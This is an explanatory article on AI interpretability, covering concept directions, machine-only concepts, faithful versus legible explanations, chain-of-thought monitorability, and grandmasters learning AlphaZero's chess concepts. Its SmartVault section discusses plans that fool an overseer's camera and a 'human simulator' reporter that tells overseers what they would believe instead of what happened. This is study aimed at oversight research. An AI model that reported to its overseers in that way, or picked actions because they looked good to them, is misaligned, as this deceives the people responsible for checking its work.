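# Making the concepts inside AI systems understandable to people

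## Why people cannot simply read what an AI system knows

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how an AI system arrives at its outputs. The field exists because developers train modern systems to do tasks such as spotting a tumour in a scan or continuing a sentence, instead of writing the rules themselves. They set up a *neural network*, a program in which layers of calculating units called neurons pass numbers to one another, and run a training process that adjusts millions or billions of internal settings (the *weights*) until the outputs are good. What the system has learned is stored in those weights, in a form that no person chose.

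Most interpretability research has looked inside networks for ideas that people already have, such as grammatical number or the safety of a king in chess. The task is harder when a system uses an idea that people lack, because somebody has to learn the idea as well as find it in the network.

### From text to numbers and back

A *language model* is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow a single word through one. The software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. This first list ignores the neighbouring words, so "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about mortgages as in one about fishing. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers fetch information from earlier tokens,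 so "water", "mud" and "fish" shift the numbers for "bank" towards the riverside meaning. Layers of neurons in between process each token's list separately. Every layer adds its result to the running list instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

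An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer while processing an input. Anthropic's research announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. Activations change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

Researchers can record all of these numbers exactly, which nobody can do for the signals in a living brain, but the record is too detailed for people to understand. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the full computation is as precise an account of a network's behaviour as anyone could hope for, yet researchers do not count having it as understanding the network. They compare it to having a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one particular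 table, which is so specific that hardly anyone would use the word again.

### Concepts as directions

People would rather read a network's workings in larger pieces. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a *concept* as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. In the paper's example, a person or program that knows what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds.

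A program trained only to predict the next token forms concepts because they improve its predictions. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with the Golden Gate Bridge. A text may call the bridge San Francisco's most famous landmark or mention its orange paint, in any of hundreds of languages. A model that groups these descriptions together predicts the following words better than one that does not, so training favours the grouping. Training does not favour distinctions that never improve predictions, and a model may well learn useful distinctions that nobody has ever drawn. As Beckmann and Queloz note, not every grouping inside a model will correspond to a human concept.

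Researchers often assume that a network stores a concept as a direction among its activations. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that each activation is a point on a sheet of graph paper. Let the direction (0.8, 0.6) stand for "bridge" and the direction (−0.6, 0.8), at right angles to it, stand for "meal". To measure how much of a concept an activation contains, we multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and add the products. The sum is the *projection* of the activation onto that direction. The first sentence below has the activation (4, 3), so its projection onto "bridge" is 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.

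| Sentence | Activation | "Bridge" | "Meal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She crossed the bridge at dawn. | (4, 3) | 5 | 0 |
| She ate breakfast at dawn. | (−3, 4) | 0 | 5 |
| They ate lunch on the bridge. | (1, 7) | 5 | 5 |

Neither neuron represents "bridge" by itself. The second has a higher value for breakfast than for crossing the bridge. The directions still separate the two ideas cleanly, and in the last sentence, which contains both, the activation is the sum of the activations for the other two sentences.

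*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives the general form, known as the *linear representation hypothesis*:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

h is the activation, b is constant across inputs, each v is the direction of one concept, and each α is the amount of that concept present. In the invented example, b is zero and k is two.

Real networks have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons. On the sheet of graph paper, a third concept could not lie at right angles to both of the others. If "ferry" took the direction (1, 0), the sentence about crossing the bridge would have a "ferry" reading of 4 even though it doesn't mention a ferry. Researchers call this crowding *superposition*. It causes fewer problems in a real model for two reasons. The model's activations are lists of thousands of numbers, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the length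 of the list. Any one text also involves few of the concepts the model has learned. Even so, crowding means a single neuron can take part in many concepts at once.

Researchers dispute how far all this holds. Schut and her co-authors call linearity a strong assumption with a surprising amount of evidence behind it, and accept that they may miss concepts a network stores in some other way. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ over when two representations count as the same. There is also a case for going back to single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, recall that the field left them because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem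 to be spread over many neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposed in October 2026 that researchers had misread much of this evidence and that most neurons in current language models have one main job. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two sceptical responses: Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood.

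If Cammarata is right, locating concepts will become much easier, but learning them may not. A person can find a neuron that has one clear function and still not know what that function is.

### What machines represent and what people represent

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, draws the problem as two overlapping circles. One circle, M, contains everything that machines represent, and the other, H, contains everything that people represent. H − M is what only people represent, while M − H contains *machine-only concepts*, which an AI system uses and people do not yet have. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports an early version of the picture, in which Kim aimed to enlarge the overlap.

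Kim's standard example of something from M − H is a move in the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo astonished commentators with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. In a talk titled *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim says players can perhaps explain the move afterwards, in pages of detail, but cannot generalise it by recognising other positions that call for the same idea. She expects much unforeseen and possibly harmful AI behaviour to come from M − H as well.

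Schut and colleagues list several things that can make a machine perform above human level: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They hope to learn the last two from machines, so M − H, the knowledge that machines have and people lack, includes new connections between well-known chess ideas as well as new ideas.

Kim uses a Korean word, *jeong*, to show why a dictionary will not close the gap. It names a feeling between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. That definition is fair, and an English speaker can memorise it in a minute, but the word rests on basic ideas in Korean culture. Kim says she would have to teach a listener a good deal about that culture before the listener truly understood it. "Affection", the nearest single English word, loses most of this meaning. Translation works when the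 listener already has the concept and lacks only the foreign word, but here the listener has to learn the concept itself. Kim expects the distance between people and machines to be greater, since two people at least both have families and want to survive.

People and AI systems can use the same word for different concepts, so the overlap between the circles is less safe than it looks. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a young child who watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short wide glass and a tall thin one, then insists that the tall glass holds more. The child and the adult both use the word "more", but only the adult has the concept of volume. The paper also cites an image classifier that had associated the label "wolf" with the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Hewitt and his co-authors suspect that a close look would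 reveal such differences in most of the apparent overlap.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that AI systems which surpass people will probably widen the gap between what machines know and what people know, and that the gap could appear to narrow only while machines were still approaching human level. They are replying to the objection that the gap will close without special effort, since language models went from barely coherent paragraphs to competent poems, code and emails within a few years, and larger models will keep converging with people until both know the same things. The reply seems right. A model that learns to write a good email has learned something people already knew, which shrinks the set of things only people know (H − M). That doesn't show whether people are learning the things only machines know (M − H).

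Kim does not think people could ever learn the whole of M, because there is too much of it and some of it may be beyond human intelligence. A listener at her talk pointed out that, however much people learn, the rest might still contain concepts that matter for safety. Kim answered that researchers will have to choose which parts to learn, and she suggested starting from a known problem, such as models' tendency to make things up.

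### Legible, faithful and understood

An explanation is *legible* if a person can read and follow it. It is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the model's behaviour. *Understanding* is a property of the person rather than the explanation. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) defines it as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject, and warns that finding an explanation clear does not demonstrate it. An explanation can be legible without being faithful or giving its reader understanding, and this happens more easily than everyday speech suggests.

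Imagine a bank whose AI system refuses a loan, and suppose that the applicant's postcode tipped the result.

- **Legible only.** The system prints "income too low for the amount requested". Anyone can read the sentence, but it is false, and an applicant who believes it has learned nothing about the decision.
- **Faithful only.** The bank hands over every weight and activation behind the refusal. The record omits nothing that produced the result, and no one can follow it.
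- **Understood only.** The system's printed explanation is a string of codes which, once deciphered, also blame income. A loan officer has compared hundreds of files, noticed that otherwise identical applicants get opposite answers in different postcodes, and can now predict the next refusal. She understands the decision with no help from the explanation.

Chess grandmasters have learned from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, by studying its moves without commentary.

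An explanation that is easy to understand but not faithful to the model's actual reasoning can do more harm than no explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects the model's real reasoning. An explanation can also increase a user's trust in a system without improving their understanding of how it works, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). Researchers have no direct test for faithfulness, so they rely on indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different measures may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

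A perfect explanation of an AI system is probably impossible. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that, in a complex environment, no AI system can perform well enough for practical use and also have an explanation that is both completely faithful and interpretable to people. This standard is strict, because a completely faithful explanation must describe all of a system's behaviour and distinguish it from every other system. A loan officer, for example, needs far less. The result still allows partial explanations, and the practical question is what they leave out.

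The distinction matters most for the *chain of thought*, the text a language model writes while working towards its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that this text often reads like a logical derivation but omits factors that shaped the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from *coverage*, whether the text contains all the steps a reader needs to reach the same answer. Confused or uninformative reasoning can score well on legibility, and reasoning in a language the user cannot read can get a full score for coverage. The leading AI developers also define legibility in different ways, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

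### Three routes across the gap

*Reinforcement learning* accounts for much of what makes recent models both capable and hard to follow. In this kind of training, a model produces many attempts at a task, a grader or an automatic rule scores each attempt, and software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, the model can reach that answer by steps that no person could follow.

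Researchers have tried three ways of narrowing the gap between what AI systems know and what people can understand. One is to teach people a system's concepts through examples, lessons or new words. Another is to have AI systems turn their activations or finished results into sentences that people can read. The third is to train models from the start to reason in forms that people can inspect.

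## The SmartVault thought experiment and the limits of teaching people

One way to oversee a capable AI system is to teach its overseers what it has learned, so that they can judge its actions themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show how this approach can fail even when the teaching goes well.

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many other devices for its owners to operate properly, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a neural network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. Software runs many sequences through the predictor, a model trained on people's ratings scores the predicted footage, and the system carries out a sequence with a high score.

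The owners cannot follow most of these plans, so they can only judge them by the predicted footage. On camera, a diamond on its pedestal looks the same as a picture of the diamond that a thief holds in front of the lens. The search selects plans whose footage looks good, so it may pick one that lets the thief succeed. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on owners adding sensors faster than their own security system finds ways round them.

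The predictor may contain the missing information. If it predicts footage of a diamond because a thief will install a fake screen, it must represent the screen somewhere in its calculations. Getting a model to report such information is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. The paper has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on clear cases, in which a model correctly predicts the consequences of an event but denies that the event happened. Questioning the predictor would not help if it had learned to predict a diamond whatever happens, because then it would have no information about the theft.

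### Two kinds of reporter

Suppose the developers add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on easy situations, where any thief is clumsy and people are sure of the right answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has worked out. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" differ in only one of these situations:

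| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes |

In one example, the predictor and the person describe the world differently. The person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor records what occupies each point in space and has no such categories. The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and converts its position into the person's terms. The human simulator reasons as the person would, using only the footage and the list of actions.

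Training covers the first two rows of the table, so it does not favour the translator. If the people labelling the examples ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator, which copies the mistake. This part of the argument is hard to fault because it assumes only that people supply the labels. It does not show which reporter a real training run would produce, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that this is not obvious. The paper seeks a method that works in the worst case, so it rejects any proposal that has one plausible way to fail. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

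### Helping people understand more

Better training labels might distinguish the two reporters. In the first proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result truthfully. If the operator exploits one software flaw out of a hundred and the observers think of three others, a reporter that imitates the observers will give wrong answers, and training will correct it. A reporter that imitates an unusually thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, will answer correctly, so training will not correct it. But that reporter will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows, such as an undiscovered effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

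The next proposal is for AI assistants to improve people's understanding by speeding up what Christiano and colleagues loosely call "doing science", which includes reading, arguing and running experiments. Better-informed operators could then stage subtler thefts and label them correctly. Nobody knows how to guarantee that the assistants are honest and do their best, but Christiano and colleagues assume this to see whether any difficulty remains.

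They argue that one does, because *gradient descent* may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, makes a long series of small changes to the weights, each chosen to reduce the network's errors. These changes can work without anyone understanding them, whereas people extend their knowledge by steps that make sense to them. They see no reason why the two processes should reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could well take much more computation to train. Even if the vault's overseers learned as much as the available computing power could teach them, the predictor would still contain knowledge they lacked. A reporter that imitated these overseers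 would pass every test, then miss a theft that relied on something they had not learned.

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that gradient descent can learn things that groups of people can't. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this plausible, but accepts that somebody might yet prove otherwise. The gap need not be large, since a single unfamiliar fact could be enough for a theft. The second assumption is that an acceptable solution needs at most slightly more computing than the unsafe system. The paper sets this limit to remove the economic incentive to build the unsafe one.

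The counterexample depends mainly on the limit on computing. It doesn't imply that people can't learn what the predictor represents, only that teaching them could take far more computing than training it. The argument as it stands doesn't apply to owners who are willing to use a hundred times as much computing, or to wait. Kim's doubt that people could ever learn everything machines represent is a separate and stronger claim. The evidence so far is mixed. Chess grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's concepts. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, has had a correct proof since November 2026, but it was found with AI and people do not yet understand it. A computer could check that proof, but the SmartVault's owners have no comparable way to check whether the diamond is safe.

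Christiano and colleagues also consider letting people adopt whatever model of the world gradient descent finds best, instead of building up to it through science. But the best model may not contain the concepts "diamond" or "robber". They call this an *ontology mismatch*, an ontology being the set of concepts that a person or system uses to describe the world. They compare it to aliens who simulate our universe giving us the code that runs it. Discovering the rules unaided might take us tens of thousands of years, but if we had the running program, we might find ourselves in it within a few years.

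People may not need to learn the machine's concepts, then, to guard the diamond. The authors ask only for honest answers to questions that people already understand, which they call *narrow elicitation*. In one example, overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. The AI does not have to teach them about viruses, but if a terrorist poisons everyone on a party's guest list, it should not blame miasma for the illness. The authors think there is a good chance this much honesty would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. Such honesty requires a workable translation from the machine's concepts to familiar ones like "diamond".

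### Whether machine concepts become alien

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, expected translation to get easier and then harder as models became more powerful. Hubinger (2019) recorded this conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* and warned that the wording was his own interpretation of Olah's views. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use muddled versions. More powerful models have clearer concepts. Olah's example was that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the less advanced AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until about human level, after which models would use concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien.

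The comparison of image classifiers supports the conjectured improvement, but the turn at human level is a guess. Hubinger suspected that the later decline reflects the limits of unaided human readers, and that overseers with AI assistance might keep up. This is the teaching proposal again, and it raises the same question of how many resources it would take.

John Wentworth is more hopeful about translation. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that the structure of the world leads different minds studying it to roughly the same concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) gave a 10–20% chance that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is basically right to reject this. In that case, Wentworth wrote, an AI system might have no faithful equivalent even of the concept "human", and nearly every technical plan for making AI safe would fail.

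In a less sweeping reply in the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised to find electrons among an AI system's concepts. He expects human and AI concepts to differ more when they concern action, and most when they depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, people call a thing "easy to understand" when it takes them little effort, and an AI system may have nothing that corresponds to effort.

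Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when translation is certain to be possible. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different concepts to do so. Alice's concept Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once Alice knows Λ, learning about one part tells her nothing more about the other.
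- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Alice can work out Λ from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container approximately meets both conditions. We can measure it anywhere in the container, and once we know it, knowing how the molecules move at one end doesn't help us predict how they move at the other.

If Alice's concept Λ is a natural latent and Bob's concepts satisfy mediation, then Bob's concepts determine Alice's. Mediation means that Bob's concepts capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, and redundancy means that this includes Λ. No other kind of concept gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his concept, or X₂, so his concepts are guaranteed to determine Alice's only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

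The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes for each batch whether heads or tails was more common. Bob thinks only about the coin's bias. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, his concept determines Carol's to within about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, where a single fair flip has one bit.

If the diamond's location is a natural latent, the theorem helps the SmartVault's owners, because a predictor whose concepts satisfy mediation must then contain the location in some form. But the theorem assumes that both sides make the same predictions about the relevant parts of the world, and the owners use the AI system because it predicts better than they do. The theorem also doesn't limit the length of the translation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two sides would still have to work out which words go with which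 concepts.

Olah and Wentworth could both be right unless alien concepts replace human ones inside the machine. Wentworth's hypothesis is mainly about whether a machine keeps human concepts, and Olah's is mainly about what it adds to them. A system could keep the concept "diamond" and also use many concepts that no person has. It could then answer the owners' questions even as M − H kept growing.

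### Human concepts inside a chess model

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such a replacement in a language-model-style network with 270 million weights and 18 layers. The network plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They took six concepts from chess teaching, such as the knight outpost, a square deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects the knight. For each concept, they trained *probes*, small programs that predict from one layer's activations whether a position contains that concept. One kind of probe looks for a direction among the activations, using as few neurons as possible.

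At layers 2 to 5, the better probes were right about 70–85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The paper concludes that the network starts with human concepts and gradually shifts towards alien ones as it computes its move.

They then tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. The network itself plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level. Expert players labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The direction-finding probes, trained on ordinary chess, gave these results:

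| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 86% | 75% |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 85% | 76% |
| Knight outposts | 84% | 72% |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83% | 77% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78% | 71% |
| Control of the centre | 77% | 73% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy as 10–20% and interpret it as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding principles. Their own figures show a smaller fall, of between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe. Some of that fall may have occurred because the probes were trained only on ordinary chess. The direction-finding probes kept most of their advantage over guessing after the change.

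The study is only weak evidence about Olah's conjecture, because the conjecture is about what happens as models get stronger, and Lomasov and colleagues compared layers within one model. The last layers of any network have to prepare its output, and this model may stop representing a knight outpost once it has used that concept to choose a move. A probe's failure to find a human concept also doesn't show that the model has an alien one. In addition, the model plays at about the level where Olah expected concepts to be clearest. A proper test would run the same probes on a series of models, from beginner level to far stronger than any person.

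### Evidence of convergence

Research on whether different networks become similar is closer to Wentworth's question. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues propose that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if one learns from text and another from images. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as part of their evidence that minds tend to share concepts.

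Part of that evidence turned out to be an artefact of model size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images and their captions. They found that some standard similarity scores rise with the length of the activation lists, even for unrelated data. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, which raises the best match between two models by chance. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

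After the correction, the results still show that more capable models increasingly agree about which things are alike, but not about how far apart they are. A global score, which compares the overall arrangement of all the items, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for a local score, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, stayed near 0.85.

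Researchers still dispute what this agreement means. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the conflicting results by showing that the measures use different standards of similarity, so two models can meet one standard and fail another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing.

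Two networks could also agree with each other and not with people, so comparisons with people matter more for the SmartVault. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million judgments, made by people and two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, about which of three objects was the odd one out. The judgments covered 1,854 objects. The researchers summarised each group's choices with 66 dimensions, such as how animal-like an object is, and the models' dimensions closely matched the human ones. Comparisons with brain activity have given less clear results. According to the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), larger models match brain activity better in several studies, but in one the advantage shrank or reversed once researchers accounted for the length of the activation lists.

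Even a close match is weaker evidence for natural abstraction than it seems, because language models learn from human writing and may pick up human concepts from the text rather than from the world it describes. These experiments also start from objects and categories that people already recognise, so they can measure the overlap between people and machines but not the size of M − H.

The overlap between how AI models and people represent meaning is growing unevenly. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models generally come closer to people, with clearer gains for time and perception. Size helped less with emotion, social inference and who is responsible for an action. Yudkowsky had predicted a similar divide, with more agreement about the physical world than about action and the mind.

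## Chess grandmasters learning concepts from AlphaZero

A probe can only detect a concept that people have already named, because they have to label examples of it to train the probe. Finding concepts that people lack requires a method that works without labels. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) developed one for chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then tried to teach the concepts it found to four of the strongest players in the world. They released a preprint in 2023, and the journal PNAS published a revised version in 2025.

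AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet it arrived at many human ideas. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many standard chess concepts from its activations. Schut and colleagues wanted to find the concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people had not, which they call M − H. Chess suits this search because players have recorded their knowledge for centuries, which gives a fair estimate of what people know. Checking whether a new idea is useful is also easier in chess than in science or medicine.

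### How to find a concept nobody has named

To choose a move, AlphaZero first uses a neural network to give each legal move a probability and estimate who will win. A search program then uses those numbers to explore continuations many moves deep, and ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones.

The method assumes that there is a reason for the preference. If AlphaZero prefers a line because its pieces become more active, then the direction that represents activity should have a higher reading along that line than along the rejected ones. The researchers do not need to know beforehand that the concept is activity. They look for any direction that behaves in this way:

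minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ J

- **v** is the concept vector, a list with one number for each neuron in the layer.
- **z⁺ₜ** is the layer's activation after t moves of the preferred line, which is T moves long.
- **z⁻ₜ,ⱼ** is the activation after t moves of a rejected line that branches off at move j. J is generally T − 5, so that every rejected line is long enough to be worth comparing.
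- **v · z** is the activation's reading for the concept, calculated as in the "bridge" and "meal" example.
- **‖v‖₁** is the *L1 norm* of v, the sum of its numbers with any minus signs ignored.

The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong at each move in the preferred line as in the rejected ones. Many vectors usually satisfy them. Minimising the L1 norm selects one whose entries are mostly zero, which fits the rule that a concept contains nothing irrelevant.

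Suppose a layer has three neurons. Subtracting the rejected line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 1, 0) after one move and (2, −1, 3) after two. The vectors (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0, 0) both give the preferred line a reading at least 1 higher after each move. The method picks the second vector, which uses only the first neuron, because its L1 norm is smaller (0.5 rather than 0.8). The example requires a margin of 1 because the formula as printed also allows a vector of zeros, which has the smallest possible norm but gives every line the same reading.

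For something AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They discard pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated almost equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

To avoid rediscovering beginners' lessons, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero and kept positions from its games where the versions chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, which gives the stronger one an expected score of about 61% against the weaker. The differences between them come from what AlphaZero learned late in training.

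To decide which layers to search, the researchers passed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and compared the *rank* of the two sets of activations. Rank is the number of independent directions needed to build every activation in a set. On a sheet of graph paper, points along one line through the origin have rank 1, and points scattered over the sheet have rank 2.

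| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than positions from grandmasters' games, so their rank is about 5% higher. Their rank at the input is slightly lower, so they are not more varied to begin with. Schut and colleagues treat the difference at layer 19 as evidence that M − H, the knowledge AlphaZero has and humans lack, is not empty, and they searched layers 19 and 23 for it. The evidence is indirect. Rank is, by their own description, only an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, and the network learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it may just draw finer distinctions among the kinds of position it trained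 on.

### The teachability and novelty filters

Many of the vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or apply only to the position they came from. The first filter tests a concept's *teachability*, meaning whether a learner who studies examples of it does better on new ones.

The student at this stage is an earlier saved version of AlphaZero. For each concept, the researchers collect *prototypes*, positions in which the same vector satisfies the same inequalities. They choose the latest saved version that picks the same best move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This version plays decent chess but seems not to have the concept. They train it on some of the prototypes, adjusting its weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the finished program's, and test it on the others.

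After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This stage, including the 20% rule for choosing a student, removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

A stronger teacher could improve a student with almost any material, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less. But the students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on the random positions, which were not chosen to illustrate that concept. Prototypes seem to be better training material in general, so only part of the improvement comes from learning the concept.

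The second filter tests *novelty*. From the activations for each set of games, the researchers extract a list of basis directions, then try to rebuild the concept vector by mixing the first k directions on the list:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

Each error is the squared distance between the concept vector and the closest mixture. If the human directions leave an error of 0.4 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the concept scores 0.1. Both sides use the same number of directions, because AlphaZero's higher rank would otherwise give it an advantage. A concept passes only if its score is positive for every value of k the researchers tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 were teachable and about 17 of those also passed as novel.

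"Novel" here means more typical of AlphaZero's games than of people's. This is a weaker property than being unknown to people, since a grandmaster may understand an idea but never play it in a tournament. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test because they found judging novelty without one too subjective. Almost any new chess idea resembles some older, more general one, and describing it in words makes the two seem more alike, because the words already refer to familiar ideas.

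### The trial with four grandmasters

All four grandmasters hold or have held a world title. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are not linked to individual players.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept in each of three phases. In phase 1, they looked for the best continuation without help. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but no commentary. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, players had two hours for phase 1, one hour for phase 2 and two hours for phase 3, and the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

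| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 puzzles |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 puzzles |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 puzzles |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 puzzle |

The preprint gives only the percentages. The PNAS version gives counts and lists the last score as 7 out of 15. The 15 is probably a misprint, because the same row lists the gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16.

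Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. Grandmaster 1 accounted for five of the eleven extra solutions, while Grandmaster 4 solved only one more puzzle out of sixteen.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the phase 1 puzzles shows what the players were up against. Chess notation names a square by its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side. B, N and Q stand for bishop, knight and queen, a move without a capital letter is a pawn move, and x marks a capture. The grandmaster wanted to play 9.Be3, moving a bishop to e3 on White's ninth turn. It is a natural choice that brings out a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5 instead, and its line continues as follows:

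1. **9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3.** Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen in the first place. The detour costs White no time, since Black has also spent a move. The only difference is that Black's pawn now stands on h6.
2. **10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4.** Black castles, which puts the king on g8. The players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured.
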